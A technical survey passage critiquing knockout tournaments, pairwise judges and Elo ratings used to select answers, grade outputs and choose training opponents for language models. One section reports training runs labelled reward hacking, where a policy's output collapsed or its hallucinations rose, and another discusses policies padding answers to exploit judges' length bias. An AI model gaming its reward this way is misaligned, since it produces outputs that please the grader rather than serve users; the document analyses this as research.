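The second use of a bracket is best-of-N selection. In 2025, Liu and others (not the group that studied ordinal feedback) introduced a pairwise reward model with knockout selection. *Reward Reasoning Model* (2025) describes a similar system, in which the judge writes out its reasoning before choosing between two answers and cannot declare a tie.

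The researchers trained this judge with GRPO on about 420,000 preference pairs, giving it a reward of 1 for choosing the preferred answer and −1 otherwise. Some pairs came from existing preference data, and GPT-4o labelled others. For most of the remaining pairs, a program checked which of two answers to a question was correct. Because the reward depended only on the judge's choice, no one had to write examples of good reasoning.

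The trained judge can select from a group in a random knockout, or compare every pair and convert the results into Elo ratings. In both formats, it can judge each match several times and take the majority verdict.

The researchers tested both formats on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems. A 7-billion-parameter model wrote eight solutions to each problem, and the selected solution counted as correct if its final answer was right. The table shows the accuracy of judges with 7 and 32 billion parameters. The numbers of calls for Elo are based on a full round robin.

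| Selection method | Judge calls | 7B judge | 32B judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knockout, one verdict per match | 7 | 88.2 | 90.0 |
| Elo, one verdict per match | 28 | 88.5 | 90.3 |
| Knockout, eight verdicts per match | 56 | 88.7 | 90.4 |
| Elo, eight verdicts per match | 224 | 88.8 | 90.5 |

Majority voting, which picks the most common final answer without a judge, reached 86.8%. An oracle that always picked a correct solution when one of the eight was correct would reach 91.7%. The 32B judge with the eight-verdict knockout closed almost three-quarters of the gap between voting and the oracle, and the 7B judge closed about two-fifths. Elo was more accurate than the knockout by at most 0.3 points, but it used four times as many calls.

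The researchers also compared these results with two reward models built for mathematics, which scored 87.8% and 88.5%. They report that the 7B judge beat both with 88.7%, but that score used eight verdicts per match. With one verdict per match, the judge scored 88.2%, below the larger mathematics model.

Accuracy rose with each elimination round. A match between a correct and an incorrect solution usually removes the incorrect one, while a match between two correct solutions always leaves a correct one. The hardest case is a single correct solution among eight, which has to win three matches. On a separate set of MATH answers, the 32B judge chose the correct one of two answers 94.3% of the time. At that rate, a single correct solution would win all three matches about 84% of the time.

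In a larger test with 32 candidates per MATH question, the 32B judge selected a correct answer 89.8% of the time with a knockout. Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B, which scores each answer separately, reached 56.3%, and GPT-4o, instructed to pick the best from a set, reached 56.9%. The knockout format alone cannot explain this gap, because the 32B judge had also trained on questions with checkable answers and reasoned at length before each verdict.

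### Elo as the training reward

*Reward Reasoning Model* used only the Elo ratings as rewards for reinforcement learning. The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter policy with GRPO on questions without reference answers. The policy wrote eight answers to each question, and each answer faced four randomly chosen opponents, for 32 matches in total. The 32B judge decided the matches, and the results determined the Elo ratings.

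The researchers' random schedule used more computation than a full round robin, which takes only 28 matches to pair each of eight answers with every other once. They suggest, however, that playing only some of the matches can save computation.

The trained policy improved steadily on two sets of difficult questions, MMLU-Pro and GPQA. This shows that Elo ratings from a pairwise judge can train a policy without an answer key. The discussion includes no comparison of Elo ratings with win rates or with a conventional reward model's scores. Elo ratings from a single group often resemble win rates after GRPO's standardisation, so the improvement may come more from the judge than from the rating formula.

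In another experiment, the judge labelled pairs of answers for DPO without a tournament. The resulting model scored 55.4 on Arena-Hard and one trained on GPT-4o's labels scored 51.9, but the confidence intervals overlapped.

### Do more rounds produce better grades?

A knockout tournament can also grade every answer. In *Knockout LLM Assessment* (Sandan, Dinh and Niehues, 2025), an AI judge gives each answer in a match a numerical score. The higher-scoring answer advances, and each answer's final grade is its average score across its matches. ArenaRL uses similar averages to rank answers eliminated in the same round, so how well these grades agree with human grades is also relevant to ArenaRL's tie-break.

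Sandan and colleagues tested the method on 1,120 expert-graded answers to university exam questions and 2,100 translations with human scores. The judges were three Llama models, and in the knockout they compared each pair in both orders. The table shows the correlation between the models' grades and the human ones, where 1 is perfect agreement.

| Judge | Exams, separate scoring | Exams, knockout | Translations, separate scoring | Translations, knockout |
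|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.400 | 0.443 | 0.050 | 0.087 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.365 | 0.558 | 0.187 | 0.259 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.615 | 0.648 | 0.397 | 0.268 |

Across all their tests, including total exam grades, the average correlation rose from 0.405 to 0.475. But the largest judge became much worse at grading translations. Sandan and colleagues suggest that it could already assess translations well one at a time, and that seeing a second translation only added noise. On the exams, the knockout helped all three judges, perhaps because a second answer supplied knowledge they lacked.

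Some of the improvement may come from averaging more scores. Separate scoring used one score per answer, while a knockout in both orders produces three to four per answer on average. A fairer baseline would score each answer separately the same number of times, perhaps with differently worded instructions. Judging in both orders also mattered, since the overall correlation was only 0.441 when the judge saw each pair in one order.

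To test whether the later rounds helped, the researchers compared answers eliminated in the first round with those that advanced. On the exams, the correlation was 0.48 for the first group and 0.56 for the second. On translations, the correlations were 0.23 and 0.15. They conclude that extra rounds made the exam grades more accurate and the translation grades less accurate.

This comparison is unreliable because the two groups contain different answers. For example, the surviving translations may all be good, and a narrow range of quality lowers the correlation even if the judge is equally accurate. Comparing the surviving answers' first-round scores with their final averages would have isolated the effect of the extra rounds.

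### Scoring all candidates in one pass

A tournament takes especially heavy computation when the question includes a video, because the judge has to process the video again for every match. In *You Only Judge Once*, Yang, Ma and colleagues (2026) train a reward model that reads the question and all the candidates together and gives each candidate a score. This takes one *forward pass* (one run of the neural network over its input).

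The software joins the candidates into one sequence with separators between them. A small added network then calculates each candidate's score from the model's internal representation at the end of that candidate. The training loss is the negative logarithm of the best candidate's share:

L = −ln( exp(r_best) / Σᵢ exp(rᵢ) )

With two candidates, this is the Bradley-Terry loss. With more, the best candidate competes with all the others at once. The model reads from left to right, so the first candidate's score takes none of the others into account, and only the last candidate's score can reflect them all. The researchers shuffled the order during training to prevent the model from favouring a position.

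With four candidates, the method was up to 3.9 times faster than scoring each one separately on questions with a video, and about twice as fast on questions with images. Processing the video takes most of the time, and the model does it only once. The time per question stayed nearly constant in a test with 2 to 16 candidates. A knockout among four candidates would require processing the video three times, and a round robin would require six.

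The main version has 4 billion parameters and was trained on 436,000 preference samples from ten datasets of human and AI judgments. It averaged 71.2% on six tests of image and video preferences, slightly above GPT-5's 69.5%. When choosing the best of four answers, it agreed with human rankings 62.5% of the time on images, well below GPT-5's 87.1%, and 50.7% on videos, close to GPT-5's 50.1%. The researchers did not test its accuracy with more than four candidates.

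They also trained versions that scored candidates separately, using the same 73,000 samples. With the language model Molmo2-4B as the starting point, joint scoring averaged 64.8% and separate scoring 54.0%. With Qwen3-VL-4B, the gap was only 2.1 points, and separate scoring was better on three of the six tests. The benefit of joint scoring therefore depends heavily on the underlying model.

Another experiment had 13 ordinary AI judges choose the best of four answers, both by comparing all six pairs and by reading all four answers in a single prompt. On videos, 12 of the judges had scores under the two methods that differed by no more than 3 percentage points. The exception, R1-Reward, dropped from 44.9% with pairs to 36.0% with a single prompt, and on images it dropped from 58.8% to 40.0%. Many judges can therefore choose from a small group without a tournament, but developers need to check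 this for each judge.

### The collapsed training runs

Yang, Ma and colleagues then used their model to supply rewards for GRPO, with four answers per prompt and 500 training steps. The policy's win rate on WildVision, where GPT-4 judged answers to image-based requests, rose from 54.6% to 60.2%. The policy maintained its performance on 24 standard image and video tests.

For comparison, they trained four policies with a reward model that scored each answer separately. Some runs updated the whole language model, and others used LoRA, which trains only a small set of added weights. The number of added weights depends on the LoRA rank. The KL coefficient sets the penalty for drifting from the starting model.

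| Reward model | Weights trained | Learning rate | KL coefficient | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint scoring | All language weights | 10 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.05 | WildVision rose to 60.2% |
| Separate scoring | LoRA, rank 32 | 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.02 | WildVision rose to 55.8% |
| Separate scoring | LoRA, rank 64 | 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.02 | Output collapsed into exclamation marks |
| Separate scoring | Full fine-tuning | 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.02 | Hallucination rate rose from 39.6% to 52.1% |
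| Separate scoring | Full fine-tuning | 1 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.5 | WildVision fell to 53.4% |

The researchers classify the third and fourth runs in the table as reward hacking. They argue that separate scores are unstable because they are absolute, whereas joint scoring compares the answers directly. But GRPO standardises the scores before they affect the policy, which makes separate scores relative too. A simpler explanation is that the reward model that scored answers separately was less accurate, as it was in the comparison on Molmo2-4B, and so had more errors for the policy to exploit.

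The training settings also differed. Both runs with reward hacking had a weaker KL penalty than the run with joint scoring, which makes it easier for the model to drift from its starting point. They also had half the learning rate, which would normally make training more stable. No run with separate scoring used the same settings as the joint-scoring run, and each setting had only one reported run. The results show that this separate reward model was hard to train with, but they don't establish that comparing answers prevents reward hacking.

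## Elo ratings for choosing training opponents

Developers of game-playing agents have used Elo ratings to choose training opponents since at least 2018, and Elo-Evolve brought the idea to language models in February 2026. The aim is to avoid predictable matches, because the policy learns little from them.

### Matchmaking in game-playing agents

Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues (2018), in *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning*, trained 30 agents together to play Capture the Flag, a team game, in a version of Quake III Arena. For each two-against-two game, the software picked one agent at random and drew three more, favouring agents of similar strength. It used Elo ratings to estimate the probability p that the first agent would beat each candidate, and gave the candidate this weight:

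exp(−(p − 0.5)² / (2σ²)), where σ = 1/6

A candidate as strong as the agent has a weight of 1, while one that the agent is expected to beat 90% of the time has a weight of 0.06. The agents earned rewards for events such as capturing a flag, not for their ratings. The only other use of the ratings was to identify weak agents to replace with altered copies of better ones. *Emergent Coordination Through Competition* (2019), which studied simulated football, also used Elo to decide which agents were eligible for this kind of evolution.

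The Capture the Flag agents won more often than strong human players, but the experiments don't show how much the matchmaking contributed, because the versions without matchmaking trained a single agent against itself. Those versions therefore also lacked the varied population and the replacement of weak agents.

OpenAI Five, a program for the team game Dota 2, played 80% of its training games against its current version and 20% against past ones. According to *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019), the older opponents were there to stop it from forgetting how to beat strategies that its latest version no longer used. Each past version i had a quality score qᵢ, and its chance pᵢ of selection was proportional to exp(qᵢ). When the current agent beat it, the score fell:

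new qᵢ = qᵢ − η / (N × pᵢ)

N is the number of past versions and η is 0.01. If the past version wins, its score stays the same. Dividing by pᵢ corrects for how often each version plays, so on average a version's score falls in proportion to the current agent's win rate against it. Versions that the agent always beats gradually disappear from training.

AlphaStar, the StarCraft II program described in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues), selected opponents by the agent's win rate against each one instead of by rating. *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives two possible weights for an opponent that the agent beats with probability x. The weight (1 − x)ᵖ, with p above zero, favours opponents that are hard to beat, and x(1 − x) favours evenly matched ones. If the agent beats three opponents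 90%, 50% and 10% of the time, (1 − x)² selects them with probabilities of 1%, 23% and 76%, and x(1 − x) with 21%, 58% and 21%. Separate win rates can also reveal that an agent keeps losing to a particular low-rated opponent.

Both approaches are still in use. *FootsiesGym* (2026), a fighting-game benchmark, draws past versions of the agent more often if the agent tends to lose to them. *Constrained Command-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning with Bandit Strategy Selection in Real-Time Strategy Games* (2026) weights opponents by x(1 − x), based on the last 32 games, and makes 10% of its draws uniformly so that every opponent can still be chosen.

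Direct tests of opponent selection are rare. *Syllabus* (2024) compared three ways of choosing training opponents in the game LaserTag: always the agent's current version, any past version at random, or past versions weighted by win rate. The three agents did equally well against an opponent that moved at random, which is an easy test. The researchers suggest that longer training might have revealed a difference.

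*Multi-Agent Training for Pommerman* (2024) selects opponents by applying a softmax to the win rates that Elo predicts, so the probability of selection is proportional to the exponential of the win rate. In its example, opponents rated 1010, 1020 and 920 have probabilities of 0.346, 0.350 and 0.304. Win rates lie between 0 and 1, so no opponent can be more than 2.7 times as likely as another, however far apart their ratings are. A rule like this needs a temperature, a constant that sets how strongly the selection favours some opponents.

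### Elo-Evolve's sampling rule

Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on prompts from the UltraFeedback dataset. The model's three opponents were Qwen2.5-14B, Qwen2.5-32B and Qwen3-8B. For each prompt, the software selected one opponent, and each of the policy's answers earned a reward of 1 if the judge, Qwen3-14B, preferred it to that opponent's answer. The researchers generated all the opponents' answers before training, so each match took only one call to the judge.

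The probability of selecting opponent M depends on the distance between its rating and the policy's:

P(M) ∝ exp(−|R_policy − R_M| / T)

A low temperature T concentrates selection on the opponent with the closest rating, and a high T makes selection almost uniform. The policy starts with a rating of 1350 and the opponents are rated 1400, 1700 and 2000, so the distances are 50, 350 and 650. With T = 200, the weights are exp(−0.25) = 0.779, exp(−1.75) = 0.174 and exp(−3.25) = 0.039. Dividing them by their sum, 0.991, gives the probabilities in the table, which also shows the policy's expected win rate under Elo's formula.

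| Opponent | Rating | Expected win rate | T = 20 | T = 200 | T = 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 1400 | 43% | 1.00 | 0.79 | 0.38 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 1700 | 12% | 0.00 | 0.18 | 0.33 |
| Qwen3-8B | 2000 | 2% | 0.00 | 0.04 | 0.28 |

As the policy's rating rises, the most likely opponent becomes Qwen2.5-32B and then Qwen3-8B. The rating affects the selection only between 1400 and 2000. Above 2000, each extra point increases all three distances equally, so with T = 200 the probability of choosing Qwen3-8B stays at 0.79.

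Matching opponents by strength makes sense under GRPO, because the policy learns nothing from a group whose answers all win or all lose. With eight answers per group and independent results, fewer than 1% of groups would be like this at a 50% win rate. At the expected win rates in the table, the share would be 37% against Qwen2.5-32B and 83% against Qwen3-8B.

But the opponents' ratings were estimated from model size and presumed ability, not match results, and they probably exaggerate the differences. A policy trained only against Qwen3-8B reached a 44.0% win rate on the AlpacaEval benchmark after 100 steps, close to the 46.4% of one trained only against Qwen2.5-14B. That would be surprising if five in six of the first policy's groups had contained no winner.

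### Results against fixed opponents and pointwise rewards

Zhao and colleagues tested the policies on two benchmarks with AI judges. AlpacaEval 2.0 measures how often its judge prefers a model's answer to a reference model's on 805 prompts. Its length-controlled version estimates what the win rate would be if both answers were equally long. In MT-Bench, the judge grades conversations out of 10. The table gives the raw AlpacaEval win rate at step 500 and the other scores at steps 100, 300 and 500.

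| Training | Raw, step 500 | Length-controlled | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33.35 | 33.59 | 7.84 |
| Pointwise GRPO | 49.01 | 34.95 / 33.23 / 37.41 | 7.81 / 7.91 / 7.79 |
| Only Qwen2.5-1.5B | 37.64 | 37.18 / 37.52 / 35.72 | 7.98 / 8.13 / 7.76 |
| Only Qwen2.5-14B | 48.20 | 35.11 / 34.98 / 35.84 | 7.98 / 7.99 / 7.99 |
| Only Qwen2.5-32B | 51.18 | 36.18 / 34.46 / 35.55 | 7.79 / 7.96 / 7.89 |
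| Only Qwen3-8B | 46.46 | 35.90 / 32.63 / 34.26 | 7.81 / 8.15 / 7.86 |
| Only Llama-3.1-70B | 47.83 | 36.22 / 35.41 / 31.86 | 7.89 / 8.02 / 7.90 |
| Elo-Evolve | 51.18 | 36.07 / 35.02 / 38.03 | 8.03 / 8.04 / 7.82 |

At step 500, Elo-Evolve had the same raw win rate as training against the best fixed opponent, Qwen2.5-32B, and a length-controlled win rate 2.5 points higher. Zhao and colleagues rank Elo-Evolve first, fixed opponents second and pointwise rewards last. But on length-controlled win rate at step 500, pointwise GRPO scored higher than training against any fixed opponent and was only 0.6 points behind Elo-Evolve. The sampling error of a win rate near 38% over 805 prompts is about 1.7 points, and the table gives only one score per setting at each step.

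The pointwise baseline also used a different source of rewards, a conventional reward model called WorldPM, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of replacing scores with matches. Another baseline, DNO, trained on answers that won and lost against Qwen2.5-14B, using a contrastive loss instead of GRPO. Its win rates stayed near those of the untrained model.

Training against the weakest opponent, Qwen2.5-1.5B, needed no rating system. Surprisingly, it gave the best length-controlled win rates in the table at steps 100 and 300, and the highest average over the three checkpoints (36.8, compared with 36.4 for Elo-Evolve), but its raw win rate was far lower than with the other opponents. Training against Qwen2.5-7B, the policy's own starting model, also needed no rating system. That policy reached a raw win rate of 49.19 and had the highest MT-Bench score of any run at step 500, at 8.05.

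Elo-Evolve also moves the policy towards the opponent with the highest rating, which isn't necessarily the most useful one. Of the three models in its pool, Qwen3-8B had the highest rating, but policies trained against it as a fixed opponent scored worst on both versions of AlpacaEval at step 500.

### The fall on MT-Bench

Elo-Evolve's MT-Bench score fell from 8.04 at step 300 to 7.82 at step 500, slightly below the untrained model's score. Zhao and colleagues explain that Qwen3-8B had become the main opponent and had "degraded significantly", from 8.15 to 7.86, so the policy adapted to a weaker opponent.

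This cannot be right, because Qwen3-8B did not train and its answers came from the cache. The scores of 8.15 and 7.86 belong to a different policy, the one trained only against Qwen3-8B. Longer training against those answers might lower MT-Bench scores, but Qwen3-8B is unlikely to be the whole cause of the decline. The policy trained against Qwen2.5-1.5B fell further over the same steps, from 8.13 to 7.76, and pointwise GRPO, which had no opponent, fell from 7.91 to 7.79. Overtraining or noise in the benchmark would explain all three declines.

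Only the policy evolves, although Zhao and colleagues call the method co-evolutionary. The opponents' weights and answers stay fixed, and the published algorithm updates only the policy's rating.

### Three temperatures

Zhao and colleagues also trained Elo-Evolve with temperatures T of 20, 200 and 2000. With T = 20, the policy played Qwen2.5-14B almost exclusively until about step 500, then switched to Qwen2.5-32B, and by step 600 played only Qwen3-8B. Its rating reached 2400, the highest of the three runs, but at step 900 its raw AlpacaEval win rate dropped from 50.8% to 43.6%. With T = 200, the opponents changed gradually, the rating reached 2300, and performance remained strong. With T = 2000, opponent selection was close to random, the rating reached only 2000, and AlpacaEval results were consistently worse.

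The poor results at T = 2000 are the best evidence that selecting opponents by rating helps, because the same three opponents were available in every run. However, the study has no run with a fixed schedule (such as Qwen2.5-14B, then Qwen2.5-32B, then Qwen3-8B), which might work just as well. Repeated runs would also be needed to rule out chance.

The final ratings don't reliably measure which policy was best. If a policy beats every opponent 80% of the time, its rating settles 241 points above that of whichever opponent it plays. It would reach 2241 if it played only Qwen3-8B and 1641 if it played only Qwen2.5-14B. A run that plays more matches against Qwen3-8B can therefore end with a higher rating without being any better.

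Zhao and colleagues again attribute the collapse at T = 20 to a decline in Qwen3-8B, but the cache rules this out. The collapse may have happened because the matches had become too easy. A rating of 2400 implies a 91% win rate against Qwen3-8B, so almost half of all groups of eight would contain only winners. In a group with one loser, GRPO gives the loser an advantage of −2.65 and each winner only 0.38. Training would therefore consist mostly of large corrections for rare losses, some of which would be errors by the judge.

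### The published rating update

The algorithm adds up the rating changes from all matches in a batch:

new R = R + Σ K × (Sᵢ − Eᵢ)

With K = 32 and 128 matches, winning 10 percentage points more often than expected raises the rating by 32 × 12.8, or about 410 points. That would take the policy from below Qwen2.5-14B to above Qwen2.5-32B in one step. Even if the rating were correct and the games evenly matched, luck would typically move it by about 180 points per step.

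The rule would also overshoot. If the policy is really 10 points stronger than an opponent with the same rating, it should win 51.4% of their matches instead of 50%. Those extra wins would raise its rating by 59 points on average, leaving it 49 points too high. The next correction would be larger and in the opposite direction.

The reported ratings move much more slowly. With T = 20, the main opponent changes when the policy's rating passes 1550 and 1850, the midpoints between the opponents' ratings. The reported switches at about steps 500 and 600 imply that the rating rose roughly 300 points in 100 steps, or 3 per step. Over the whole run, it rose from 1350 to 2400 in at least 900 steps, an average of no more than 1.2 points per step.

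These figures fit an update that averages over the batch instead of summing. Under that rule, winning 10 percentage points more often than expected raises the rating by 3.2 points, while luck typically moves it by only 1.4. The software probably used an average or a similar scaling, in which case each match had an effective K of 0.25. Using the printed formula with K = 32 would likely make the choice of opponents erratic.

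### The 300-word limit

AI judges may prefer longer answers, so Zhao and colleagues automatically give a reward of 0 to any answer more than 300 words longer than the opponent's. If other answers in the group win, the overlong ones receive negative advantages.

The rule still allows a lot of padding, since 300 extra words can more than double the length of a short answer. It also stops working when every answer in a group is too long, because all the rewards are then equal. The limit depends on the opponent, so switching to an opponent that writes longer answers lets the policy write longer ones too.

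The AlpacaEval results suggest that answers did get longer. Elo-Evolve raised the raw win rate by 17.8 points over the untrained model but the length-controlled win rate by only 4.4. At step 500, the gap between the two measures was 1.9 points when the training opponent was Qwen2.5-1.5B and 16.0 when it was Llama-3.1-70B. Differences in the length of the opponents' answers could explain this pattern, though measuring the answers would test this directly. Pointwise GRPO had no opponent to limit the length of its answers, yet its gap of 11.6 points was slightly smaller than Elo-Evolve's 13.2.

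### When Elo selection did not help

*PrefPO* (Singhal, Tambwekar and Maamari, 2026) used Elo to choose which prompts to compare. The method improves the instructions given to a language model without changing the model. It repeatedly selects two prompts from a pool. GPT-4o answers both, and GPT-5 picks the better answer and explains its choice. GPT-5 then rewrites the losing prompt, and the new version joins the pool.

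The standard version selects the two prompts at random. PrefPO-Elo starts every prompt at a rating of 1500, uses a K of 32, and selects the two prompts with the highest ratings. Singhal and colleagues tested both versions on IFEval-Hard, a set of 148 tasks with instructions that a program can check, such as a word limit. A task counted as solved only if GPT-4o followed the instructions in all 20 attempts. Random selection solved 82.4% of tasks and Elo selection 81.1%, a difference of two tasks, which is well within the margin of error of about 6 points. Prompts also grew more with Elo selection, to an average of 6.4 times their original length, compared with 4.7 times with random selection.

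Singhal and colleagues suggest that one verdict per match gives too little information to rank prompts. Each run had only 15 comparisons and ended with 17 prompts in the pool. The selection rule makes the problem worse. After the first match, the winner has 1516 points, the loser 1484 and the rewritten prompt 1500, so the loser is in third place. From then on, at least two prompts have 1500 points or more, and a prompt that falls below 1500 never plays again. One wrong verdict can therefore eliminate the better of two prompts, although a rewritten version of it remains.

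The result from *PrefPO* shows that Elo selection can be no better than random selection when each competitor plays only a few matches. It does not show that Elo-Evolve's matchmaking fails, because Elo-Evolve has far more data, with 128 prompts per step and only one rating to update. Singhal and colleagues propose combining several verdicts on each pair or selecting a more varied set of prompts.

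## What a single rating can and cannot represent

The differences between Elo ratings have to predict every match in a pool, which works only if the results are consistent with each other. If A beats B at odds of 2 to 1 and B beats C at odds of 3 to 1, Elo's formula requires A to beat C at odds of 6 to 1, or 86% of the time. Balduzzi and colleagues prove that ratings can reproduce a full set of win probabilities exactly only if every three players satisfy this condition:

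ln(odds of A over B) + ln(odds of B over C) + ln(odds of C over A) = 0

A cycle always violates the condition, because all three terms are positive. Results without a cycle can violate it too. If A beat C only 75% of the time, A would still be the best player and C the worst, but no ratings would match all three results.

### What Elo fits when the results don't add up

Elo still produces ratings in such cases. Suppose every pair plays equally often and the ratings change only after a whole batch of matches. Each player's change is then proportional to this sum over its opponents j:

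Σⱼ (observed share of wins against j − predicted share of wins against j)

Balduzzi and colleagues show that the ratings stop changing exactly when each player's predicted total score equals its observed total. The predictions for individual opponents can still be badly wrong, as long as the errors cancel. A Bradley-Terry fit to a full round robin ranks players in the same order as their win rates because both depend only on these totals.

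In rock, paper, scissors, each move beats one of the other two and loses to the other, so it scores 1 point across the two matches. Equal ratings predict the same total (0.5 + 0.5 = 1), so the ratings stay equal. They give each move a 50% chance of beating either of the others, although the winner of every such match is certain.

Balduzzi and colleagues also point out that copies of a beaten opponent inflate a player's rating. If a second, identical scissors is added to rock-paper-scissors, rock beats two opponents and paper loses to two. After a full round robin, the fitted ratings put rock 92 points above scissors and paper 92 points below. Elo then predicts that rock beats paper 74% of the time, although rock always loses to paper. Near-copies are common among answers sampled from one policy, so an answer's rating depends partly on how often the policy writes the kind of answer that loses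 to it.

### Adding a second set of numbers

To represent cycles, Balduzzi and colleagues developed *multidimensional Elo*. In its simplest form, each player i has a rating rᵢ and two further numbers, aᵢ and bᵢ. With ratings in log-odds, the predicted probability is:

P(i beats j) = σ(rᵢ − rⱼ + aᵢbⱼ − bᵢaⱼ)

The extra term changes sign when the players swap places, so the two win probabilities still add up to 1. Suppose rock, scissors and paper have equal ratings, and (a, b) spaces them evenly around a circle of radius 2, in that order. The extra term is then 4 × sin(120°) = 3.46 for rock against scissors, scissors against paper, and paper against rock. The model gives the first player in each pair a 97% chance of winning. A single rating per player cannot produce all three of these probabilities.

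Balduzzi and colleagues fitted both rating systems to the results of eight Go programs. Among them, two versions of AlphaGo, one with a value network and one with a policy network, formed a cycle with an older program called Zen.

| Match | Observed | Elo | Multidimensional Elo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value network beats policy network | 70% | 41% | 72% |
| Policy network beats Zen | 100% | 67% | 98% |
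| Zen beats value network | 60% | 42% | 55% |

Elo got the favourite wrong in two of the three pairings, while the extended version got all three right. But the extended version has two extra numbers per player, which make it easier to fit 28 pairings, so predicting matches left out of the fit would be a stronger test.

*Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) describes a counterpart for language models, the General Preference Model. A network computes a vector for each answer from the prompt and the answer's text, and a similar formula turns two vectors into a predicted preference. The model can therefore represent cycles among answers that no one has compared. But in both systems the extra numbers only have meaning against a particular opponent, so someone must decide which opponents to count before either system can supply a reward.

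### Match order and the K-factor

Online Elo ratings also depend on the order of the matches. Suppose a player starts at 1500, K is 32, and all its opponents stay at 1500. A win raises the rating to 1516. The player is now the favourite, so a loss lowers the rating by 16.7 points, to 1499.3. A loss followed by a win ends at 1500.7. The later result counts for slightly more, even though the player has one win and one loss in both cases.

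The order of results matters more with longer streaks. Ten wins followed by ten losses leave the player at 1452, while ten losses followed by ten wins leave it at 1548. Halving K reduces the gap in the two-match example to about a quarter, but it also slows learning. Against an equally strong opponent, an incorrect rating loses half its error in about 15 matches with K = 32 and in about 480 with K = 1. Chance in the match results also keeps moving the rating, typically leaving it about 53 points from its true value with K = 32 and 9 points with K = 1.

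Boubdir, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Elo Uncovered*, tested how match order and the K-factor affect Elo rankings of language models. They simulated 1,000 matches between two models, shuffled the results into up to 10,000 orders, and tried K-factors from 1 to 64. The ratings were stable when the better model won at least 60% of its matches. When it won only slightly more than half, a single order could put the weaker model ahead, especially with a high K. Averaging the ratings over 100 orders made them much steadier.

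When people compared models' answers to 400 prompts, the order of the matches affected the ranking more for an evenly matched pair than for a lopsided one. One Flan model beat another 64% to 36%, and their ranking hardly changed with the order. Two Dolly models split their matches 51% to 49%, and their ranking varied with the order.

A low K can also give the wrong ranking. In another simulation, A beat B 75% of the time, B beat C 51% of the time, and A never met C. With K = 1, the average ratings over 100 match orders put C ahead of B, at 1361 to 1343. With K = 16, B was ahead, at 1341 to 1333. Boubdir and colleagues suspect that ratings changed too slowly at K = 1, and a calculation supports this. B loses points to A early on, but C plays only B, so C's rating takes a long time to fall as well. After 1,000 matches per pair, Elo's rule would leave C about 20 points too high relative to B,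 which is more than B's true lead of 7 points.

Boubdir and colleagues recommend averaging ratings over at least 100 orderings of the matches. This removes the effect of order but not the luck in the results. A model that wins 51% of its matches in the long run has about a one in four chance of losing more than half of 1,000 matches, and shuffling those matches won't show that the resulting ranking is wrong. A Bradley-Terry fit doesn't depend on match order, so it needs no shuffling. Yan and colleagues use a compromise that needs less computation. They update the ratings once per batch, make the updates smaller over time, and choose matches using the average of past ratings.

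The order of matches doesn't matter when rating a stored game or a written answer, because its quality is fixed. A policy changes during training, so its recent results should count more. Online Elo gives recent results more weight, so it is better suited to rating the policy, as in Elo-Evolve, than its individual answers.

### Drift when the pool changes

An answer's rating can also change when competitors join or leave, even if its quality stays the same. Suppose a pool of equally good answers has settled at 1500, and a developer adds the same number of better answers that beat the old ones 73% of the time. The new answers also start at 1500. Each win transfers points from the loser to the winner, so the average stays at 1500 while the new answers rise to near 1587 and the old ones fall about 87 points, to near 1413.

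If the developer then removes the old answers, the remaining ones average 1587. A new answer of the same quality starts at 1500, which is 87 points too low. A rating of 1550 may therefore represent different quality from one month of training to the next. Opponents with fixed ratings prevent this drift if they stay in the pool and their ratings are accurate.

### How often AI judges' preferences form cycles

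Cycles matter more the more often AI judges produce them. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Xu, Ruis and colleagues, 2025) measured them using answers from three models at a time to the AlpacaEval instructions. The judge compared each pair in both orders, twice per order, and the researchers averaged its preferences. Later studies used other tasks and larger groups. The table compares the results with the rate of cycles for a judge that decides every match by coin toss.

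| Judge | Compared | Share with a cycle | Coin tosses |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-Turbo | Three answers to an instruction | 4.0–8.5% | 25% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | Three answers to an instruction | 20.9–22.9% | 25% |
| GPT-5.2 | Four answers from RewardBench 2 | 5.0% | 63% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Four answers from RewardBench 2 | 8.2% | 63% |
| Four smaller judges | Three summaries, for coherence | 0.8–4.1% | 25% |
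| The same four judges | Eight summaries, for coherence | 33–50% | Over 99.9% |

GPT-3.5-Turbo's judgments were close to random. Xu and colleagues found that the order of the answers affected at least one of its three comparisons on more than 96% of instructions. GPT-4-Turbo produced the most cycles when all three models were similarly good. Judging each pair in both orders produced 17% to 44% fewer cycles than using a random order, but some remained even where order didn't affect its verdicts. Asking the judge to reason step by step reduced position bias but increased cycles. Allowing ties increased both.

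*Voting with the Graph* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports the rates for GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek-V3.2. The results on summaries come from *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability* (Gupta and Kumar, 2026), which used 30 documents and asked each judge about each pair three times. Eight summaries contain 56 sets of three, so even if only 1% of sets are cycles, many groups of eight will have at least one. The judges' cycle rates also varied greatly between documents. On one document, 17 of Mistral Small's 56 sets were cycles, slightly more than the 14 expected from coin tosses.

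*LFQA-HP-1M* (2026), a dataset of preferences between long answers to questions, reports cyclic preferences at rates of 4.7% for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama-4 and 15.3% for Gemini-2.5. These rates appear to cover only cases in which two verdicts form a chain, such as A over B and B over C. If so, a judge choosing at random would complete the cycle half the time by preferring C over A, and the reported rates are higher than they would be as shares of all sets of three answers.

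Cycles in individual comparisons mostly disappear in averages. Xu and colleagues found none in the overall win rates among 20 models when the judge saw each pair of answers in both orders. The win rates still didn't perfectly fit a single rating per model. GPT-4-Turbo won 50% of the time against GPT-4o, which implies equal ratings. GPT-4o won 68% against Claude 3 Opus, so GPT-4-Turbo should have done the same, but it won 72%.

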